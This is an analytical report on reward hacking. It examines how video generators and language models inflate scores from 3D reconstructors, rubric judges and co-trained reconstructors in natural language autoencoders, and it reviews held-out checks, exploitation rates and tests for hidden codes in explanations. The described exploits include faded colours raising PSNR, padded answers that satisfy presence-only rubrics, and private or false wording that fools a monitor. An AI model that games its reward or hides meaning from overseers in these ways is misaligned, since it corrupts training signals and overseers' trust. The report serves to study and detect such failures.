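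The local part of the reward also improves results under the second reconstructor. Training on the whole-video error alone raised PSNR by 1.1 decibels under either reconstructor, about half of LoGo's gain. Ma and colleagues also tried scoring whole frames or 2D image patches instead of voxels. On the hard paths, voxels reached 17.2 decibels under Depth Anything 3, compared with 16.4 for frames and 16.2 for patches. They explain that the camera in a generated video doesn't follow the requested path exactly, so the same patch can show different parts of the room in different videos.

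### What a new reconstructor leaves unchanged

Replacing VGGT with Depth Anything 3 changes the depths and cameras, but the program still compares the colours of two pictures in the same way. Any trick that exploits this comparison will therefore work with both reconstructors.

Loss of contrast is a simple case. Suppose a policy moves every colour 10% closer to mid-grey and leaves the geometry as it was. If the estimated depths stay the same, every difference between a frame and its drawing shrinks by 10%, and the squared difference falls to 81% of its old value. PSNR rises by

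$$10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{0.81} \approx 0.9 \text{ decibels}$$

under VGGT and under Depth Anything 3 alike. The transferred share is 100%, and the room is no more solid than before. A contrast loss of about 21% would produce LoGo's whole gain of 2.1.

This possibility is realistic, because the blur and dull colours mentioned earlier appeared when Ma and colleagues trained on the local reward alone. That run raised PSNR by 2.3 decibels under VGGT and 2.2 under Depth Anything 3, so 96% of the gain transferred. The second reconstructor's score did not reveal the blur or the dull colours.

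The fall in epipolar error is therefore the most useful number in the LoGo results. Epipolar error depends on where points are and not directly on their colour, so fading the picture doesn't lower it. It fell by 26% with the full recipe and by 28% with the local reward alone. Both runs probably made the scenes more consistent, but the PSNR figures don't separate gains due to geometry from gains due to softer pictures.

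A reward can also avoid comparing colours in the first place. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, follow individual points through a video with a tracking model, and use VGGT's depths and cameras to predict where each point should be. The error is the average distance between the two positions:

$$E = \frac{1}{N} \sum \lVert \hat{\mathbf{p}} - \mathbf{p} \rVert$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ is the predicted position, $\mathbf{p}$ the tracked one, and the sum runs over the $N$ valid combinations of point and frame. Yin and colleagues argue that colour differences only add noise to a measure of geometry. They ranked videos with this error to build 25,600 training pairs.

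VIGOR depends on VGGT both to predict where points should be and to select which points to score. To avoid sky and bare ground, it uses only the 20% of patches that get the most attention in VGGT's early layers. A policy could lower the error by making those patches easy to track while letting the rest of the scene drift. To test for this, researchers would have to replace VGGT in both roles or measure epipolar error on points chosen some other way.

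### Did LoGo repair the image quality?

To counter the duller pictures, Ma and colleagues blended in the whole-video error, as in the formula above, and interrupted the geometry training at regular intervals with steps that rewarded other things. Some of those steps used HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The table gives HPSv3's score at each stage and the visual-quality score from VideoReward, which also predicts human preferences but was not used as a reward in any run.

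| Lingbot2 training | HPSv3 | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.09 | 0.21 |
| Local reward only | 4.47 | 0.32 |
| Local reward, with HPSv3 and camera steps | 4.94 | 0.38 |
| Full recipe | 5.18 | 0.37 |

HPSv3 was held out only in the first two rows. From the third row on, it was used in training, so the rise from 4.47 to 4.94 is expected whether or not the pictures improved. The HPSv3 column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the full recipe repaired the damage the local reward seemed to cause.

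The last increase, from 4.94 to 5.18, is somewhat better evidence, because both runs included HPSv3 steps and differed only in the blending. The VideoReward score didn't improve, however, going from 0.38 to 0.37. Ma and colleagues also plot consistency against HPSv3 for stretches of training without the HPSv3 steps, and there too the blend loses less quality for the same consistency. That plot supports the blending more than the table does, though the quality score still comes from HPSv3.

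VideoReward and HPSv3 also conflict on whether the local reward did any damage. Under that reward alone, the HPSv3 score fell by 0.62 and the VideoReward score rose by 0.11, and both changes are more than 25 times their standard errors. Neither model had influenced that run, so either one of them has an error the other doesn't share, or they measure different things. HPSv3 was built for still images and may penalize blur more, while VideoReward scores whole clips and may reward steadier objects. The sample pictures that Ma and colleagues show support HPSv3, but there are only a few, and the average scores can't show which model is right. If VideoReward is right, there was no damage to repair, and even if HPSv3 is right, the recovery in its score can't show that the repair worked, because training pushed that score up.

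### World-R1's reward and its results

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *World-R1*, trained two sizes of Wan 2.1, a text-to-video model, with Depth Anything 3 as the reconstructor. Depth Anything 3 converts each generated video into Gaussian blobs and estimates the camera's path. The geometry reward is the sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

- A program draws the blobs from the estimated camera path, and the score is 1 minus the LPIPS difference between the drawings and the video.
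- Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, grades a picture of the blobs from a viewpoint well away from that path.
- The estimated camera path earns a higher score the closer it is to the requested one.

HPSv3 gives a fourth score, which rates how the frames look. The unusual viewpoint helps reveal flat scenes, which, like cardboard props, can look right from the original camera but wrong from anywhere else.

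For their main results, Wang and colleagues reconstructed each finished video with 3D Gaussian splatting, rendered the reconstruction and measured PSNR, which rose from 17.40 to 27.63 for the small model and from 19.76 to 27.67 for the large one. They cite the original splatting method and a software library for this step, not Depth Anything 3, so the reconstructor may well differ from the one used in training. But both represent scenes as 3D Gaussians, and LPIPS, one of the three measures they report, is also the one used in the reward. This makes the test much closer to the training evaluator than LoGo's epipolar error is.

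The 10-decibel gain in PSNR is also too large to come from better geometry alone. Some of it probably comes from following the camera instructions more closely. Wang and colleagues rendered each scene along the camera path requested in the prompt, so a video that ignores that path will match poorly even if its geometry is consistent. In a separate test of camera control, training reduced the small model's translation error from 62.94 to 2.76.

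One ablation, a run that leaves out a component, works as a partial held-out test. Without the score that compares drawings with the video in its reward, the small model still gained 7.74 decibels, reaching 25.14. That is about 76% of the full gain, on a measure that no longer had a direct counterpart in the reward, so the policy had not just learned to reduce the difference between the drawings and the video. But Qwen3-VL was still grading pictures drawn from the same Gaussian reconstruction, so errors in that reconstruction could still have contributed to the gain.

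Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure may inherit biases from the reconstruction. As a check, they report a multi-view consistency score (MVCS), which they call reconstruction-independent. It rose from 0.974 to 0.989 for the small model. MVCS does not use the Gaussian blobs, but Ma and colleagues describe it as a depth-only version of reprojection PSNR. It therefore needs depth estimates, and how independent it is depends on which model supplied them. Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare the videos.

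### A Gaussian gain with worse epipolar error

Ma and colleagues reran World-R1's method as a rival to LoGo. In this comparison the reconstructors swap roles, since Depth Anything 3 belongs to World-R1's reward and VGGT is held out. With UniWorld as the base model, the results on TrajectoryBench were mixed:

| Measure | Before training | After World-R1's method |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR with Gaussian reconstruction | 17.5 | 18.2 |
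| PSNR with Depth Anything 3 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| PSNR with VGGT | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Epipolar error (lower is better) | 1.260 | 1.401 |
| VideoReward, visual quality | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The Gaussian measure, which is the closest to the reward, improved most, so someone using it alone would have reported an improvement in geometry. The gain measured with VGGT was less than half as large, and epipolar error got 11% worse. On real scenes from DL3DV, the Gaussian measure also improved, from 16.6 to 17.3, while epipolar error worsened from 1.510 to 1.926, a change of about four standard errors.

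One possible explanation is that the Gaussian blobs, which are flexible enough to reproduce the frames from the original camera positions, did so without forming a coherent scene. Another is that the pictures became softer, which would raise all three PSNR figures and could account for the lower VideoReward score. Softening doesn't obviously explain the higher epipolar error, though, and both causes may have acted together.

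The result is weaker evidence about World-R1 itself, because Ma and colleagues were testing a competitor's method and had to adapt it to a model that World-R1's designers never used. UniWorld takes a camera path as input, whereas Wang and colleagues worked from text and built the path into the random noise from which the video starts. When Ma and colleagues reran the method on the other base models, it changed little on Lingbot2, and on Lyra2 it raised the Gaussian measure by 0.4 decibels without changing epipolar error. The original training may have worked much better. Still, the UniWorld run shows that a Gaussian gain can come with worse epipolar error, so the large gains in World-R1's own paper would be more convincing if it also reported epipolar error.

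### VideoGPA with its reconstructor replaced

VideoGPA, the first example in this report, took its reward from VGGT. In the ICML version, Du and colleagues calculate all reprojection measures with Depth Anything 3, "to prevent circular evaluation". The improvement in reprojection error nearly disappears. For videos that start from an image, the error falls from 0.485 to 0.483, compared with 0.687 to 0.638 in the results described earlier.

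The two results don't come from the same outputs, so dividing 0.002 by 0.049 doesn't give a valid transferred share, though the quotient is 4%. Epipolar error uses neither reconstructor, yet its value for the untrained model is 0.706 in one set of figures and 0.585 in the other. The videos or the way of measuring them must therefore have changed, as well as the reconstructor.

The conference version covers three base models, and its measures point in different directions:

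| Base model | Reprojection error | PSNR | Epipolar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX, from an image | 0.485 → 0.483 | 22.85 → 21.24 | 0.585 → 0.539 |
| CogVideoX, from text | 0.445 → 0.422 | 21.47 → 21.24 | 0.584 → 0.548 |
| CogVideoX1.5, from text | 0.548 → 0.556 | 16.79 → 14.88 | 0.685 → 0.567 |

Epipolar error improves and PSNR worsens in all three rows. Reprojection error, which adds the squared pixel difference to LPIPS, improves in two rows and worsens in the third because its two parts move in opposite directions. LPIPS, the part of the reward that a neural network computes, falls in all three rows, while the pixel difference, found by subtracting the separately reported LPIPS from the reprojection error, rises.

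VideoGPA's improvement may still be real. Epipolar error wasn't used to choose its training pairs, and it fell by 6 to 17% on three base models, which is good evidence that points stay closer to where a rigid scene would put them. A fall in PSNR can also have harmless causes, such as sharper textures or a camera that moves further, which make a scene harder to redraw. But the claim that the trained model's frames agree better with a single 3D scene depends on the reprojection measures, and when Depth Anything 3 replaces VGGT in those measures, only the text-driven CogVideoX shows a clear gain.

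## Language models scored by judges that gave no reward

A reconstructor can check a video against geometry, but no comparable check exists for a medical answer or an essay, so the training evaluator is usually a judge with a rubric. A second opinion is easy to get, because another judge can score the same text with the same rubric. But the rubric is also part of the training evaluator, so changing the judge replaces only part of that evaluator.

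### From a rubric to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. The judge reads a response and returns $g_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ holds and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A positive weight marks something the response should contain and a negative weight something it should avoid. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

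Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the policy answers: "Hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, and see a doctor if it is large." Two judges might grade the answer like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor and explains why | 3 | not met | met |
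| Recommends butter | −2 | not met | not met |

The strict judge's reward is $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$ and the lenient judge's is 1. Only the strict judge's reward gives the policy an incentive to learn to explain why. If the answer went on to recommend toothpaste, which is also bad for burns, neither reward would change. A stricter judge doesn't fix this, because the rubric mentions only butter.

### One policy, two judges and a panel

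Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI devote most of their paper to these two faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they ran the training twice, changing only the judge: once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs far more to run.

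A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions. Unlike the Autorubric probe, this test changes only the judge. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%. In science, the figures were 76% and 92%.

Under the weak judge, the training score rose throughout training in both fields. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about the middle of training, then fell to 0.36. Its score for the science policy rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. Under the strong judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close throughout.

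### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of what the policy was learning was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per field. Let $N_k = 1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it now. The **exploitation rate** is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

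$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. Here is a toy case with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| B | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| C | 4 | not met | met | 1 |
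| D | 2 | met | met | 0 |

A, B and C are newly credited, with a total weight of 12. B is the only one that all three panel judges reject, so the rate is $3/12$, or 25%. C doesn't count against the policy because one panel judge accepted it. Under a majority rule, C would count and the rate would be $7/12$, or 58%. D is an old mistake, so the measure ignores it. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because of the unanimity rule, but that holds only if the three judges are not all too strict in the same places.

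The rates need a baseline from before training. The panel gave the untrained model about 25% of the available medical credit. Out of 100 criteria, the weak judge missed about 7 that the panel accepted and credited about 10 that it rejected. That makes about 28 credits, of which 10, or 37%, were wrong before training began. The same rough calculation for each run gives:

| Training run | Wrong credits expected from the judge's ordinary errors | Observed exploitation rate |
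|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 37% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 43% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 18% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's starting rate in medicine is therefore not unusual, and the 26-point rise is the sign of hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces hacking but does not eliminate it. Their medical figures also fit a milder interpretation, in which the strong judge kept making its ordinary mistakes and the policy never learned to cause more of them.

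One weakness of the rate is that it is a share, so it also rises when real improvements run out. The policy writes new answers at every checkpoint, and some criteria will go from unmet to met by chance even if it has stopped learning. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the weak-judge runs, because the training score was still going up while the panel's score was going down.

Larger policies had the same problem. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

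### HealthBench as an outside check

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge policy kept most of its gain on a benchmark that had no part in training. Its score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 0.015 over the last 250 steps. That is about a fifth of the 0.078 gain, although the paper reports 25%. Each configuration was trained only once, so part of a drop this small could be luck.

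### How the judges go wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The burn rubric can illustrate them:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted some of them. The lenient judge did this when it credited advice about doctors that came without a reason.
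- In 35%, the judge credited something the response never stated. It might read "cool the burn under the tap" and assume the 20 minutes.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting ice in place of running water.

The most common mistake was to credit a criterion when part of it was missing, which the grading instructions told the judges not to do. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these mistakes reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics, not quirks of one model. If so, the panel presumably makes some of the same mistakes, and those go uncounted because a credit counts as wrong only when the panel rejects it.

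On about 3,200 criteria in each field, the panel judges' agreement with human experts was between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76, so the panel is no better than the strong training judge by this measure. In the separate test on Qwen's answers, each panel judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if the judges' errors were correlated.

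### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the **self-internalization gap**, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. The policy then assigns a probability to every word fragment (token) of those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without it. The gap is

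$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, would write much the same answers as it does with the rubric in front of it.

Answers written with the rubric visible are a good target. When the untrained model could read the rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts, about twice the highest score the weak-judge policy reached without the rubric.

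The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and level off will correlate well anyway, so the position of the peak is better evidence. In every run the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint. When the training judge is weak, developers can therefore use the gap, but not the reward, to decide when to stop training. But the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

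### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by having the same panel of three models compare, without the rubric, answers from the untrained model and answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel models received each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality.

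With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. A cross-tabulation by majority vote, which leaves out ties and so gives slightly different percentages, shows how often the verdict flipped:

| | Without the rubric: untrained model better | Without the rubric: trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric: untrained model better** | 51 | 8 |
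| **With the rubric: trained model better** | 304 | 69 |

On 304 of these 432 prompts (70%), the same three models preferred the trained answer when they had the rubric and the untrained answer when they didn't.

Changing the judge while keeping the rubric could not have shown this, because a fault in the rubric affects every judge that uses it. Every judge who applies the burn rubric correctly gives the answer with the toothpaste advice the same reward as the answer without it. A policy could learn to add such advice to every answer, and the transferred share could still be 100%.

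The rubrics in this experiment leave a lot of room for that. About 90% of their weight goes to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% goes to criteria that cover errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. In the ratings without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

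A stronger training judge helped here too. With the weak judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons without the rubric.

These numbers leave some doubt about whether the trained model's answers are really worse, because the rubric favours long answers and the judges without it had instructions that penalised them. Those instructions made conciseness one of the scoring dimensions and tied the score for factual correctness to the number of errors, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. The judges also had to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

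The analysis of individual claims supports this. As the answers to a prompt met more of the presence criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims did not change. No people compared these answers. A patient may well prefer the shorter answer, but a doctor looking for completeness may not. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the rubric's structure correlational, and suggest testing this directly by reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones.

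The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for errors and unwanted content. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the verdict flipped against the trained model on 33% of prompts. But the rating still fell while the HealthBench score rose, so the HealthBench curves are good evidence that the gains didn't depend on one judge or one set of rubrics, and weaker evidence that the answers improved.

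### Three smaller checks

Three other projects from 2026 rescored trained policies more briefly. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, trained a model to review scientific papers (they are a different team from the one behind LoGo). Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, trained models to write essays like those of students at a chosen level. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. What each check can show depends on what it kept fixed:

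| Project | What changed | What stayed the same | What the trained policy is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActReview | The judge | The reviews and the questions put to the judge | Rival systems |
| SWIM | The scorer's architecture, or the essays it learned from | The policy's essays and the scoring scheme | The same policy before reinforcement learning |
| Query rewriting | The judges, the rubric and the text they grade | The search engine and the model that writes the answers | Policies trained without the rubric |

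ActReview needed a new judge badly. GPT-5.4 had rewritten its training data, written a rubric for each training example, scored the reward and then served as the main judge of the results. For the check, GPT-5.4, Claude and human annotators each compared the same 200 pairs of outputs, without knowing which system had written which. They answered general questions about accuracy, depth and usefulness and did not use the training rubrics. These are the policy's overall win rates, with ties counted as half a win:

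| Rival system and task | GPT-5.4 | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbtAct, finding weaknesses | 59.1% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepReviewer-14B, finding weaknesses | 73.6% | 72.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini, finding weaknesses | 60.5% | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| RbtAct, suggesting revisions | 59.4% | 58.2% | 59.8% |
| DeepReviewer-14B, suggesting revisions | 68.5% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini, suggesting revisions | 54.3% | 55.6% | 54.7% |

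The GPT-5.4 column is slightly the lowest on average, though it should be the highest if the policy had learned to score well with GPT-5.4 in particular. The clearest exception is the narrower question of how actionable the suggestions were compared with DeepReviewer's, where GPT-5.4 gave the policy 83.6%, Claude 78.0% and people 77.3%.

These win rates don't measure a reward gain, because the policy had also gone through supervised training on 90% of the data, which alone could explain much of its lead. Ma and colleagues also had people rate the model before and after reinforcement learning, on 175 examples from recent papers. On a scale from 0 to 2, usefulness rose from 1.61 to 1.68 and the adequacy of the proposed fix from 1.51 to 1.70, while the validity of the criticism barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.68. They acknowledge that this check can't rule out some remaining dependence on GPT-5.4.

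SWIM compares the policy before and after reinforcement learning. The reward came from an automated essay scorer, which grades traits such as content, organisation and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). The reward was higher when the grades were closer to the requested ones. For example, if the requested grade was 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the scorer gave a 3, the reward for that trait was 0.8. Do and colleagues measured the results with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when requested and assigned grades agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

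| Scorer | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 0.474 | 0.618 | +0.144 |
| Scorer with a different architecture | 0.479 | 0.598 | +0.119 |
| Same architecture, trained on the test essays | 0.501 | 0.647 | +0.146 |

The transferred shares would be 83% and 101%, but these are approximate because the first row averages five splits of the data, while the other two rows come from a single split.

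All three scorers were trained on human grades of real student essays from the same collection, so they may rely on the same shortcuts, and another result in the paper suggests they do. Do and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 247 essays for which they had requested low grades. Real essays at that level contain about 1.04 grammar errors per 100 words. The model's essays contained 0.16 before reinforcement learning and 0.00 after. Yet agreement for conventions, measured with the training scorer's grades, improved from 0.317 to 0.460. In one example, the policy answered a request for an overall grade of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 with 33 words of correct English, and the scorer gave the requested grade. The scorers may be grading short, thin essays as badly written.

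Some of the improvement also appears on other measures. Sentence structure and vocabulary variety in the low-grade essays moved close to those in real students' writing. Do and colleagues say that automated scoring can't replace human judgment of whether the essays resemble student writing, but they collected no human ratings.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard checked whether their query-rewriting model had learned to exploit its reward. The reward combined a measure of search success with a language model's score for the rewritten query, based on a rubric drawn from expert comments on about 100 examples. A separate model answered each question using the passages that the rewritten query had found. Two judges then rated each answer from 1 to 10, given the correct answer but not the rubric.

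This test is demanding because a query that looks good to the rubric's judge improves the final answer only if it also finds better passages, and judges who have the correct answer are less likely to be fooled by style. When the search returned three passages, adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating, rescaled to 0–1, from 0.743 to 0.755. With ten passages, the rating rose from 0.753 to between 0.759 and 0.762, depending on the rubric's weight. Both judges scored every policy trained with the rubric higher than the one trained without it.

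The differences are small, about a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale, and come from single training runs. They are also differences between two reward designs, so they show that the rubric added something useful but not how much of the rise in reward during training was real. Bansal and colleagues also warn that a rubric that works on the expert-graded sample may fit other queries less well, and they recommend that experts regrade examples periodically.

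## When the reconstructor is trained together with the model it scores

In a natural language autoencoder, the evaluator is a reconstructor that keeps learning from the policy's outputs, whereas VGGT and the rubric judges stayed fixed while a policy trained against them. The score can therefore rise because the policy improves or because the reconstructor adapts to the policy's outputs, and the training curve alone can't distinguish these causes.

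### Training the pair

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method to put a language model's internal state into words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). As a target model reads a text, a program records its activation, $h$, at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The policy, which the paper calls the verbalizer, receives $h$ in its prompt in place of a word and writes an explanation, $z$, of four or five short passages. The reconstructor then uses $z$ to produce $\hat h(z)$, its prediction of $h$. The policy and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model.

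The policy's reward is the negative squared distance between the activation and the prediction:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The policy learns from this reward by reinforcement learning. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict $h$ better from the explanations the policy has just written. Progress appears as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

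where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reward does not require explanations to be in English, and in some early runs they degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a **warm start**. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text before each activation, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next words. The policy then learned to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict activations from the summaries. The warm start alone typically brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

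During joint training, a penalty also keeps the policy from drifting too far from its warm-start writing style. The policy maximises

$$\text{average of } r \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's current distribution of outputs and $\pi_0$ its distribution after the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty discourages gibberish, but it gives the policy no particular reason to prefer a true sentence to a false one in the same style.

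### What the reward leaves open

Suppose the policy writes "market" whenever a story takes place in a forest. A fixed reconstructor that uses the ordinary meaning of the word would predict the wrong activation, so the policy would lose reward and stop doing this. A reconstructor trained with the policy can learn that "market" means a forest. The reward then rises, even though the explanation misleads everyone else.

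It therefore takes separate evidence to show that an explanation identifies the activation, is readable, and is true. An explanation identifies the activation if it carries enough information to distinguish that activation from others. It is readable if that information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. It is true if its claims about the source text or the target model are correct. The reward measures only how well this one reconstructor can identify the activation from the explanation.

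*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives three invented names. The theme may be enough for the reconstructor to produce something close to the right activation, even though the names are wrong.

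Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, extend the problem to claims about the model's reasoning. They imagine an explanation that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to predict the activation. Replacing the stated purpose with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the prediction.

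### Freezing the reconstructor

The simplest way to separate the policy's progress from the reconstructor's is to stop updating one of them. Let $S(a, b)$ be the score that the reconstructor from update $a$ gives to explanations from update $b$. The rise over the first 200 updates then has two parts:

$$S(200,200) - S(0,0) = \underbrace{S(0,200) - S(0,0)}_{\text{new explanations}} + \underbrace{S(200,200) - S(0,200)}_{\text{new reconstructor}}$$

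Lek and colleagues report figures for both kinds of change in Qwen2.5-7B. A reconstructor scored the initial explanations at 0.332 and those from update 200 at 0.466. It was frozen, so the rise can't come from the reconstructor adapting.

Over the same 200 updates, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units for the new explanations and 5.7 for the initial ones, so most of what it learned applied specifically to the new explanations. It may have learned private conventions, or learned to use legitimate details that the earlier explanations lacked.

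The 0.134 and the 38.8 are evidently on different scales, so they can't be used to work out the size of each part of the gain. Lek and colleagues don't say which version of the reconstructor they froze. An early version would have been trained only on the old style of explanation, while a version from update 200 has already trained on the new ones and may be biased toward them. The test also used a variant of the method with a different reward, so the standard method may behave differently.

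Lek and colleagues warn that a frozen reconstructor measures transfer to old explanations, not the pair's joint progress. If its score stays flat, the new explanations may still contain more information in a form the old reconstructor wasn't trained to use. A rising score is more informative, but the frozen reconstructor is an earlier or later version of the training evaluator, so it isn't a held-out evaluator, and the policy may have learned to exploit errors that all these versions share.

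### Does the wording hide a code?

The model and the reconstructor could also hide information in word order or odd phrasing, where a reader wouldn't notice it. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score here is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction:

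| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mostly on meaning and very little on exact wording. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reached the same conclusion with another measure. When an outside model reworded an explanation without changing its meaning, the result moved only 2.1% of the way toward the result for an explanation of a different activation.

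These results are evidence against codes in the phrasing, but not against codes that use false claims, because paraphrasing preserves those claims. If the policy writes "market" to mean a forest, a paraphrase might write "marketplace", and the reconstructor could still recover the forest.

### Retrieving the activation and getting one fact right

Denamganaï used the pair's own reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor compared the correct explanation with eight explanations from other conversations. The correct one won all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent version of the same explanation with one claim made false, the original won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so this result is consistent with chance.

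A human overseer would probably do no better, since this reconstructor was trained with the policy and the test compares its predictions with the real activation. The labels are imperfect, though, because Denamganaï treats the policy's own explanation as the true one, and that explanation may already contain mistakes.

Perfect retrieval is less impressive than it sounds because conversations usually differ in topic. A policy could also earn much of its reward by quoting the source, which would tell the reader nothing about how the target model interprets the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant whose policy reads twelve consecutive activations, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a reconstructor on just the last twelve tokens of the source, without any explanation. It explained 0.64 of the variance,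 compared with about 0.8 for the variant itself.

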